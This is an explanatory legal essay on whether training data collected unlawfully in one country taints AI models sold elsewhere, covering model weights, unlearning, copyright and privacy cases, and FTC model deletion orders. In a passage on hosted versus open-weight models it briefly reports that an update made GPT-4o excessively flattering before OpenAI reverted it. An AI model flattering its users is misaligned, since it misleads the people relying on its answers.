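# Does unlawful data collection in one country taint an AI model deployed in another?

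## What would it mean for a model to be tainted by its training data?

Developers train an AI model by gathering examples, often millions of texts, photographs or recordings, and running software that adjusts the model until it handles them well. Much of this material comes from the open web, and collecting it may infringe copyright, breach a website's terms of use or violate data protection law. A *tainted model* is a model trained at least partly on unlawfully collected data. Whether that history has legal consequences is a separate question, and a harder one when the data was collected in one country and the model is on sale in another.

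A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company copies several million photographs of faces from the social media accounts of people who live in country A, whose law forbids this without their consent. The company has its offices, staff and computers in country B. It uses the photographs there to train a face recognition model, which judges whether two photographs show the same person, and no law of B clearly forbids the training. It offers the model to customers in country C through a website, where they upload photographs and receive an answer, and as a file they can download and run themselves. A chain of shops in C downloads the file and connects it to its cameras. By the time anyone complains, the company has deleted every photograph it copied.

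### How training turns data into weights

The company's model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes. At the start the weights are more or less random and the answers are useless. Training then repeats one small step. The software feeds in some photographs, measures how wrong the answer is, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

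new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that one weight increases. A photograph affects the model only through this slope. After the step, the software no longer needs the photograph, but the change to the weight remains. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers of the largest general-purpose models process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the training photographs.

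So the company in B loses nothing it needs when it deletes the photographs. Weights are static files that stay the same between uses unless someone retrains the model (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). An engineer can't simply subtract one person's photograph from them, because the software calculated each adjustment from weights that all the earlier photographs had already changed, which mixed their contributions together. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a particular training example inside a model's weights. The sure method is to train a new model on a dataset that leaves the example out, but this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Machine unlearning, the search for cheaper methods, mostly offers approximations. *Rethinking Data Quality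 for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study with people who build such systems, notes that a person can demand deletion of a record under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the record's influence on a trained model remains.

Withdrawing a dataset may achieve little. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of faces from the web, from its website in June 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports Microsoft's explanation that the research challenge was over, while *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to a lack of consent. A research group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version, along with models already trained on it. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) trained new models on a refined copy with about 5.8 million images of 93,000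 people. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses another copy and acknowledges that the original collectors did not ask the people pictured for consent. Missing consent does not make a collection unlawful everywhere, so these models are not automatically tainted. But if a court did find the collection unlawful, Microsoft's withdrawal would not remove the taint from any of them.

A model could be tainted by what its weights contain or by how it was made. On the first view, the weights are objectionable to the extent that they still hold something of the photographs. This is why memorisation, the storage of training material in a form that lets the model reproduce it closely, matters so much in copyright cases. On the second view, the taint comes from someone having copied what they had no right to copy, and no later change to the weights undoes that. Utsunomiya and colleagues defend the second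 view with a thought experiment in which engineers repair the model perfectly, so that its outputs match, for every input, those of a model retrained without the disputed data. They argue that liability still stands because it arose at the moment of copying, much as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them.

The analogy works well against the company but does less to show that the repaired model is itself unlawful, since a thief's guilt does not settle what should happen to whatever the thief built in the meantime. Utsunomiya and colleagues fill that gap with the law of remedies, arguing that courts may strip a wrongdoer of its gains and that this remedy sometimes extends to the model.

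### Four events, several countries

Four events matter legally between the taking of a photograph and a camera in C recognising a shopper: collection, training, release and use. Collection is the copying of the photographs, training produces the weights, release makes the model available to others, and use means running it on new input. Different companies can carry out these events in different countries. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that developers can easily move a finished model across borders, although the legality of training or deploying it may vary between jurisdictions.

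The variation matters because of territoriality, the principle that a country's law governs acts done on its own territory. Copyright follows it closely, and the standard example is the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) describes separate claims over training, use and release. Getty alleged that Stability had copied about 12 million of its images for training, that some outputs reproduced Getty's pictures, and that offering the model for download in the UK was a further infringement. Stability replied that all the training had taken place outside the UK. Getty had trouble proving that any copying during training happened in the UK, according to A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world*, and it dropped the training claim shortly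 before closing submissions. Stability is a UK-registered company with developers in the country, but University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) stresses that this did not help Getty, because what counted was the location of the computers.

The place of training also determines which defences a developer can raise. Utsunomiya and colleagues compare the rules in Japan, the EU and the United States. Japan has an exception for information analysis, which does not apply if the use unreasonably prejudices the copyright owner. The EU permits text and data mining if the developer had lawful access and the owner has not opted out. American judges weigh the four factors of fair use and consider collection and training separately. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held in June 2025 that training on lawfully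 acquired copies of books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies remained actionable. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) argues that if a deployed model reproduces a protected work, the copyright law of the place where the output appears applies, wherever the operator keeps its servers.

Data protection law, by contrast, can apply to a foreign company because of where the people whose data it handles are. Clearview AI, an American firm, collects face images from the public web and sells searches of the resulting database to police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) held that British data protection law covers this processing because it relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, even if Clearview's customers do the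 monitoring. In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, interprets the decision as covering companies anywhere that wish to monitor UK residents. The Court of Appeal scheduled three days in October 2026 to consider the question, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). Clearview is the nearest real parallel to the invented company, but it still holds tens of billions of face images, while the company in B has only the model's weights.

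### What a remedy can attach to

A court or regulator can respond with an order directed at the data, the model, the company or access to a market. These choices have very different effects, and an order that barely affects one company can put another out of business.

Removing unlawfully obtained data does not alter the weights of a model already trained on it. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum reports that the *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic, within thirty days of a final ruling, to remove the pirated book files it had downloaded, but this would not change models trained on those files. Deletion would affect Clearview more because its product is the database. The firm has argued that a data deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

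An order can also target the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) finds that other public enforcers and private litigants are taking up the remedy. Deletion is the most severe of several possible remedies. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a proposal based on US law, would let a court disable only the affected parts of a modular model, bar the model's use for as long as lawful development would have taken, or impose a continuing royalty. It reserves destruction for exceptional cases.

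The company pays fines and damages, and its model can stay in service. *Bartz* cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and the British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million. Such a penalty matters more to the company in B if someone can collect it there.

The remaining target is market access, which lies most plainly within C's own territory. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in this way. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points to a mismatch between the order, which restricted a service within Italy, and the complaint, part of which concerned personal data that training had already worked into the model's parameters. The European Parliament wants to go further and keep models off the EU market unless their training met EU copyright rules, even if it took place elsewhere. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that this resolution has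 no legal force. A market ban leaves the model running everywhere else, which limits how much it can help the people of A, but it also means C doesn't have to order the destruction of a model that customers in B may use lawfully.

### Hosted access and downloaded weights

The company's website gives customers in C hosted access, meaning they send photographs to the company's servers and receive answers while the weights stay in B. The downloadable file gives them a complete copy of the weights.

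When a model is hosted, a court can deal with one party, the host, which is able to comply. A host can monitor use, revoke accounts, change the model or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month.

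Bengio and colleagues think removing a model file from hosting platforms is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined one can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. In its 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA, a US government agency, cites the French company Mistral AI, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users pass pieces of a file to one another.

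On the other hand, the download, unlike the website, puts a copy on a computer in C, where a local business runs it. That business, the chain of shops, has premises and a bank account there. But it never saw the photographs, and it may have adjusted the weights for its own cameras, so that its file no longer matches the one the company released. Casper and colleagues note that such successive modifications often cross jurisdictions and make it harder to say who is accountable.

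A customs officer is in a weaker position in both situations. Hosted access sends only questions and answers over the border. A download brings the whole model into C, but as network traffic, so there is no parcel to open. Lawyers already dispute whether import rules written for goods cover downloads. D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges* recounts Stability's argument that the British provisions on dealing in infringing copies apply only to tangible articles and exclude software offered on a website. If a model arrived on a hard drive or inside a camera, the officer would at least have an object to detain.

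### Who could complain, and where

Several groups could bring claims against different defendants over the invented model. Utsunomiya and colleagues stress that claims in copyright, contract and unfair competition can overlap, so a developer with a good defence to one may still lose on another.

| Possible claimant | Complaint | Forums to try |
|---|---|---|
| People in A whose faces the company copied | Unlawful collection and use of their data | Regulator and courts of A; courts of B, where the company is; courts of C, where the model runs |
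| Photographers who own copyright in the pictures | Copying during collection and training; possibly the model itself | Courts of A and B for the copying; courts of C for the download |
| The social network | Breach of its terms of use | Courts that the terms name, or those of B |
| Shoppers in C | The shops' use of face recognition on them | Regulator and courts of C, against the shops |
| A rival that paid for licensed photographs | Unfair competition | Courts of C, where the two compete, or of B |
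| The chain of shops | It may have to stop using a model it relied on | Courts that its contract or licence names |

Public authorities can also act without a claimant. Data protection regulators in all three countries might investigate, and C's customs service or market regulator might try to keep the model out. Enforcement faces a different obstacle in each country. Authorities in A have the clearest breach of their own law, but the company has no staff or property there. Courts in B can seize the company's computers, but only if they find that it broke a law they apply. C has the customers, but the data collection and training happened elsewhere.

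Even with a willing court, a claimant may recover little. People whose public photographs Clearview had collected settled class claims against it in the United States. A federal appeals court set the settlement aside in 2026 because the representative of the nationwide class had not signalled agreement to a deal whose benefits the judges considered meagre, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

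## When has the US Federal Trade Commission ordered models deleted, and can it act on data taken abroad?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, has required companies to destroy models since 2019. A *model deletion order* requires a company to destroy a model because of how its training data was obtained. American writers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for surrendering wrongful gains.

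The FTC has no general data collection statute to enforce, so it relies mostly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. So FTC data cases usually start with a broken promise about data that the company might have collected legally if it had been open about it.

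For years the FTC punished companies but let them keep their algorithms. According to JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, Google paid $170 million for unlawfully collecting children's information, and Facebook paid $5 billion for deceiving users about their privacy controls in breach of an earlier order. Neither company had to give up a model. When the photo storage firm Everalbum agreed in 2021 to delete its models, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction". Eight cases show the extent of that change.

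| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | An app promised Facebook users not to take identifying details, then took them | Algorithms and equations that came from the app's data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Models developed with users' biometric information |
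| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper notice to parents and their consent | Models developed with the children's information |
| Edmodo, 2023 | An education platform collected children's data without valid consent | Models developed with data that lacked consent |
| Ring, 2023 | A maker of home cameras unlawfully reviewed customers' private videos | Models developed from reviewing and labelling older recordings |
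| Rite Aid, 2023 | A pharmacy chain used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Algorithms developed with the system's images |
| X-Mode, 2024 | A data broker sold location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places | Products built from past location data, with exceptions |
| Avast, 2024 | A security software firm sold users' browsing records without adequate notice and consent | Models and algorithms derived from those records |

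### From Cambridge Analytica to Avast

Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, describes how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained personality scores for American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app that paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their profile data. At first, half of the participants refused to share their profile data. The app then added an assurance that it would not download names or other identifying information, but it still collected each user's Facebook ID.

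About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had never used it. Kogan used the participants' survey answers and the pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone, so he could score the friends as well. The resulting model was tainted, though it was much simpler than a face recognition network.

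The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the app's data, along with any "algorithms or equations" and other work product that came "in whole or in part" from it. Within the same ten days, the company had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. Within thirty days, it had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. For material held by the ICO or another authority, the time limit began only when the authority returned it.

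The later orders repeatedly use the phrase "in whole or in part," so the FTC does not have to show how much the disputed data contributed to a model, which would be very hard to measure. But a company can lose a model whose quality comes almost entirely from lawful data, and critics of the remedy object to this.

Everalbum's case was closer to that of the hypothetical face recognition company. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), a notice from an American privacy group, Everalbum had told people it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned it on. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union.

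The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Everalbum had ninety days to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software computes from a face to compare it with others, and every model developed even partly with biometric information from the app's users. If a user consented by the ninety-day deadline, Everalbum could keep that user's embeddings but still had to delete the models.

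The cases against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Edmodo fell under a different law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from children under 13. The collection itself was therefore unlawful, whatever the companies had promised. WW's app Kurbo tracked children's food, weight and activity. A court approved WW's settlement in March 2022. The FTC allowed WW to keep children's data if it later obtained their parents' consent, but this exception did not apply to models. According to the newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022), WW had ninety days to delete any model developed partly with information from children in the Kurbo programme, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

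The Edmodo order was narrower. The company ran an online platform for schools and, according to the complaint, left teachers to obtain consent without giving them the information they needed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) covers a model only if Edmodo developed it with children's information that lacked both parental consent and authorisation from a school. Edmodo could therefore keep a model trained only on properly authorised data. The FTC lists the deletion of models among the settlement's main terms, and the legal blog post *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo* reports deadlines of sixty days for the data and ninety for the models.

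The FTC announced that Ring, the doorbell and camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, would have to delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. In the order the court entered, the FTC (2023) limited this to models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as having come from the review and labelling of recordings from before March 2018. Under this wording, a company with careful records would have to delete more than one that had never tracked which videos went into which model. The Everalbum order contains no such limit, although a company with poor records would struggle to comply with either.

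The last three cases were less directly about training data. Rite Aid's pharmacies used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or accused people whom the system had wrongly matched. The FTC mainly objected to careless use, but the settlement still required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. X-Mode could keep its past location data if it obtained consent or removed anything that could identify people or sensitive places. Avast had collected browsing records through software that promised to protect users' privacy, and sold them through its subsidiary Jumpshot. It paid $16.5 million and had to delete the records it had passed to Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from them.

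The Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Kurbo orders rely on a sworn statement from the company that it has deleted the material. A false statement exposes the signer to prosecution for perjury. The Everalbum order also allows FTC staff to demand records, interview employees and pose as customers. These powers help if an employee talks or paperwork survives, but they would not reliably reveal a copy of the weights on a private hard drive.

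Cambridge Analytica's history is a warning that certified deletion may be incomplete. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the companies delete its users' data. Kogan and the British affiliate SCL Elections certified that they had, but Phillips records that other people or organisations still held the data, or models based on it.

### The authority behind the remedy

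The FTC Act does not mention destroying models, but it authorises the Commission to order a company to cease and desist when it finds a violation of Section 5. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court held that courts should not interfere with the Commission's choice of remedy unless the remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. Phillips cites later decisions that allow the Commission to write orders broad enough to prevent practices similar to the one it found.

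Destroying an old algorithm may not prevent new deception, and a ban on further false statements would do so more directly. The best justification for deletion is probably that a company that keeps using the model keeps profiting from the deception, even after it stops lying. The Cambridge Analytica order follows this reasoning in a separate clause, which permanently forbids the company to use, sell or benefit from anything that originated in the app's data.

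But Phillips does not make the argument. The opinion describes the algorithm clause in one sentence and defends the order only with general authority on remedies. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never responded to the complaint, so the Commission took the facts as alleged and decided the case by default. The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* noted that the order's practical effect was unclear because the company had already closed.

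Rebecca Slaughter, acting chair of the FTC in early 2021, gave a fuller rationale in a passage that Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes. She pointed out that the agency routinely made companies give up money they had earned through deceptive marketing. On this view, the Everalbum order applied the same principle to a company that had taken data instead of cash.

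Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency seek a permanent injunction directly in federal court. In April 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this provision does not allow the agency to obtain monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement. The justices read it as addressing ongoing or imminent conduct, not compensation for past conduct.

*AMG* does not forbid model deletion, because deletion is not a payment. The ruling probably made deletion more attractive to the FTC, which had lost its main way of taking money from first-time violators of Section 5. But a company could use the ruling's reasoning to argue that destroying a model it trained years ago is a form of disgorgement. The FTC could reply that the company runs the model every day, and that an injunction against continuing use is forward-looking.

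The agency can also avoid Section 13(b) by issuing orders through its own administrative procedure, as it did with Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. An obstacle to this route is *Heater v. FTC* (1974), in which a federal appeals court held that the power to issue cease-and-desist orders did not include ordering refunds for past violations. The agency has a stronger legal basis in cases about children's data, because Congress has made the collection itself unlawful and set civil penalties for it.

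No court has chosen between these arguments in any of the eight cases. Cambridge Analytica defaulted and the other seven companies settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and waived judicial review. In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, the company likewise admitted only the facts necessary for jurisdiction and waived any appeal. Judges approved several of the settlements, but both sides had signed them, so no one argued against them in court.

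The settlements show other companies what the FTC may demand, and a company with customers, staff and bank accounts in the United States may give up a model rather than face years of litigation. But a settlement binds only the company that signed it and those who act in concert with it. It does not establish that the FTC could impose the same terms on a company that refused, and a developer with no assets in the United States has much less reason to sign.

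### OkCupid's photographs and Clarifai's models

A case from March 2026 shows another limit. In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, a face recognition company based in Delaware, asked a founder of the dating site OkCupid for photographs. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid did not restrict how Clarifai could use the data.

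OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and related companies, and Clarifai was none of these. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its corporate affiliate Match had concealed and denied the transfer for years. The agency opened its inquiry after a 2019 *New York Times* article and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

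The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve a settlement, which the FTC filed in a Texas federal court for a judge's signature. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. The order runs for twenty years and requires them to report on their compliance after a year, keep certain records and answer the agency's requests. It does not require them to pay money or delete anything. Clarifai, which had asked for the photographs and trained models on them, is not a defendant.

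The FTC did not fine OkCupid because it had no authority to do so for this type of violation, as Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) explains. That limit does not explain the lack of a deletion clause, because the agency had obtained one from Everalbum under the same section of the same Act.

The more important difference is that Everalbum and Ring had each collected the data and built the models, so one order could cover both. OkCupid broke the promise, but Clarifai had the photos and the models. To order their deletion directly, the FTC would have needed a legal claim against Clarifai, which had made no promise to OkCupid's users. It could have tried to argue that accepting the photos was unfair. Or it could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete them, much as it required Rite Aid to instruct third parties, though Clarifai might have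 ignored the request.

Clarifai says it deleted the material anyway. On 7 April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan welcomed this but said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the issue baseless and accused Democrats of inventing it.

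Clarifai's assurance about the data carries more weight than its assurance about the models, because it formally certified the first to the FTC, while the second is known from a politician's office. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime, but no FTC order binds Clarifai, so keeping a model would not breach one. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) also raises the possibility that licensed copies or derived models survive elsewhere. The deletion came more than eleven years after the transfer.

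### Can the FTC act on data taken abroad?

Courts normally presume that an American statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Congress did so for the FTC in the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which added 15 U.S.C. 45(a)(4) to Section 5. Under this provision, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they cause, or are likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or if they involve material conduct there. The FTC may then use all its usual remedies, including restitution to victims in other countries.

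The US SAFE WEB Act is temporary. Congress renewed it in 2012 and again in 2020, when *Public Law 116–173* (2020) moved its expiry from 30 September 2020 to 30 September 2027. If it lapsed, the FTC would have to rely on the older, vaguer reference to commerce with foreign nations in the FTC Act's definition of commerce.

The invented face recognition company copied photographs of people in A, trained in B and sold in C. Substituting the United States for each country in turn shows what the paragraph can do.

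Suppose the United States is B and an American firm has taken the data of people in A. The firm trains its model and makes its decisions in the United States, which should count as material conduct there. The FTC would then have authority over the firm, but it would still have to find an unfair or deceptive practice. If the firm had misled people in A about what it would do with their pictures, as Everalbum allegedly misled its users, the case would be fairly ordinary. If it had copied public photos and promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, which requires showing that people in A suffered a substantial injury. That is difficult when the harm is the loss of control over a photograph they had posted publicly.

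The older orders treat foreign users inconsistently. Everalbum had to destroy any model developed with the biometric information of its app's users, and the order's definition of a user does not mention nationality or residence. But the duty to ask for consent before future training does not apply to products that Everalbum offers only outside the United States. The Edmodo order excludes education services that the company provided to foreign governments, so a model trained only on data from those services would not have to be deleted. The OkCupid complaint does not state where the users lived, and PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* notes that some may have been outside the United States.

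If the United States is country A, the home of the people in the photographs, a foreign company that deceives Americans to get their data can foresee that the injury will occur in America. The Cambridge Analytica affair fits this pattern well, even though the company was registered in Delaware. Kogan worked at a British university, his British company owned the app, and a British affiliate of Cambridge Analytica signed the contract. Alexander Nix, the chief executive, was a British citizen living in London. In settlements with the FTC, Nix and Kogan agreed to delete the data and the work product that came from it. Avast, which was based in the United Kingdom, also settled with the FTC.

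None of these defendants contested jurisdiction, so we can infer little from the cases about what would happen if one did. A company with no American assets could ignore the order, and the FTC would need help from authorities in the company's home country. Under the SAFE WEB Act, the FTC says it can share confidential information with foreign law enforcement agencies, assist their investigations and exchange staff with them. Sharing evidence may persuade a foreign regulator to open its own case, but it does not oblige a foreign court to enforce an American deletion order.

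The hardest case is when the United States is C, meaning that a foreign firm has taken foreigners' data, trained the model abroad and then offered it to American customers. The people whose data it took are outside the United States, so it is hard to argue that any injury to them occurred there. The sale is conduct in the United States, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that the sale itself is unfair, or that it is a material part of the original taking. The FTC could argue that each sale rewards the taking and gives the firm a reason to repeat it. But this would stretch the statute further than any of the eight orders did, and after *AMG* a court might be reluctant to accept it. Even if the court agreed, a ban on American sales would be much easier to defend than an order to destroy weights stored in B.

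The FTC would have a simpler case if the model harmed Americans. If a US retail chain used it and wrongly accused customers of theft, the agency could proceed as it did against Rite Aid. Such a case would rest on how the chain used the model, and the origin of the training photographs might never come up.

False claims about sourcing are the most promising route, because they work for any of the three countries. If the company in B tells American buyers that everyone in its photographs consented, the FTC would have to show that the company made the claim, that it was false or misleading, and that it mattered to buyers. Phillips notes that the law presumes express claims to be material, which removes much of the difficulty. Whether people in A consented becomes a question of fact. How the photographs were taken abroad is then evidence that the claim was false, and the company made that claim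 in the American market.

The rest of the Cambridge Analytica case offers a partial precedent. The company's website claimed that it took part in the EU-US Privacy Shield, a scheme under which American companies promised to protect personal data they received from Europe. Its certification lapsed in May 2018, but the claim stayed up until at least November. The Commission found this deceptive. The false claim was enough for that finding, so the Commission did not decide whether the company had broken European data protection law.

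A false claim may be easy to prove and still not lead to deletion. Cambridge Analytica's app got its data through a lie, so the algorithm was a product of the deception. When a company lies to customers about a finished model's sources, the lie helps sell the model but did not help build it. The obvious remedy is to stop the claim, and perhaps to tell the customers the truth. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, an American face recognition company, of falsely claiming that it had trained its software on millions of faces, when the images came from about 100,000 people. The settlement restricted what IntelliVision could claim but did not require it to delete the software. That dispute was about accuracy and the size of the dataset, not lawful collection, but it suggests that an argument over remedies would start with restricting the company's claims.

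A violation of A's data protection law would not be enough by itself in any of these situations. The FTC enforces Section 5 and particular American statutes, and Congress has not given it authority to enforce other countries' laws. A foreign violation may help to prove that a promise was false, or that people suffered an injury they could not avoid, but the agency must still prove its case under American law. Its current leadership is also wary of foreign rules. Biometric Update's *FTC warns companies not to soften policy* reports that the chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that weakening encryption to comply with British or European online safety laws could itself violate Section 5.

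None of the eight orders required a company to destroy a model because data had been unlawfully taken from people abroad. South Korea's privacy regulator has ordered this over its own residents' data, in a case involving Alipay. The Cambridge Analytica order comes nearest, because its algorithm clause covers everything the app collected. Phillips counts at least 30 million identifiable Americans among the 50 to 65 million friends of survey participants, so some of the others may have lived in other countries. But the deception that justified the clause was aimed at American participants. A separate part of the order covers Europeans' personal information that the company received while it belonged to Privacy Shield. It gave the company ten days to commit to continued protection or to return or delete the information, but it does not extend to algorithms built from that information.

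## Is deleting the model the right remedy?

Nearly all the companies in the FTC's cases agreed to delete their models, but OpenAI has not. In its copyright lawsuit against the company, the *New York Times* asked the court to destroy every OpenAI language model that incorporates its articles. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found no American ruling on such a request and no statute written for it. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies but doesn't require it. The judge would consider whether the claimant has suffered an injury that money can't repair, how much an order would burden each side, and whether it would serve the public interest.

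### What a company keeps after deleting the files

Suppose a court orders the face recognition company in B to delete its photographs, and the company obeys. It has still avoided paying people to be photographed and reached the market sooner than an honest rival could. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the law should take away both advantages. They draw on American trade secret cases, in which a court can use an injunction to cancel the head start a company gained from someone else's secret. They argue that if a company caught copying only has to give up the files, copying first is the profitable strategy.

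A model can also keep causing harm after the company deletes the original files, as Wilf-Townsend points out. Google researchers got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some of them with names and addresses. A model can draw unwelcome conclusions about people who were never in its training data, such as their health or sexual orientation. The company can also use the old model to help build the next one.

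A large enough fine could deter a company as well as deleting the model would. But legislators don't set fines or damages according to what a model is worth, and a company that has paid once will probably go on using the model. Privacy claimants in the United States also face courts that often refuse to put a price on lost privacy, though a court can order deletion without doing so.

Utsunomiya and colleagues base part of their case on the premise that training on protected works without permission is itself infringement. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected that premise for lawfully acquired books. The ruling does not undermine their point about deterrence, because a company can collect data unlawfully even if the training is lawful.

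### A model with 0.1% unlawful data

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful. The rule does little injustice to the face recognition company, which trained its model entirely on photographs it had no right to copy. It is harder to justify for large language models. By Wilf-Townsend's calculation, the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If Shakespeare were still in copyright and OpenAI had lost a case over the plays, the rule would require it to destroy all of GPT-4.

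In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $100 million training a language model on 10 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that such models process. It then emerges that 0.1% of the text, or 10 billion tokens, came from pirated books. At 100,000 tokens each, that is 100,000 books. The model earns a profit of $20 million a month. Training a replacement without the books would take five months and another $100 million, and the replacement would earn 2% less.

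| What to measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The books' share of the training cost, by volume | 0.1% of $100 million | $100,000 |
| Extra profit from the books over three years | 2% of $20 million, for 36 months | $14.4 million |
| Cost of deleting the model and training another | $100 million, plus five months' lost profit | $200 million |
| Payment at $3,000 a book, as in the Anthropic settlement | 100,000 books | $300 million |

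Disgorgement under American law is limited to the profit attributable to the wrong, here $14.4 million. Deletion would cost the developer about fourteen times as much, so the name "algorithmic disgorgement" is misleading. But deletion would cost less than paying the authors at the Anthropic rate. Whether deletion is excessive depends on whether a judge compares it with the developer's gain or with the number of people the developer wronged.

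If the unlawful material is a single 500-word blog post, its share of the training cost is less than a cent, but deletion still costs $200 million. Wilf-Townsend worries that anyone with such a claim could use the threat of deletion to extract a settlement far larger than the harm.

The 2% is the least certain number in the example. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's performance depends heavily on a small amount of high-quality text, such as edited books, so the books may have contributed far more than their share by volume. Wilf-Townsend thinks a rough estimate will often be enough. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that such valuation disputes could undo one of the main benefits of deletion, that nobody has to calculate a price.

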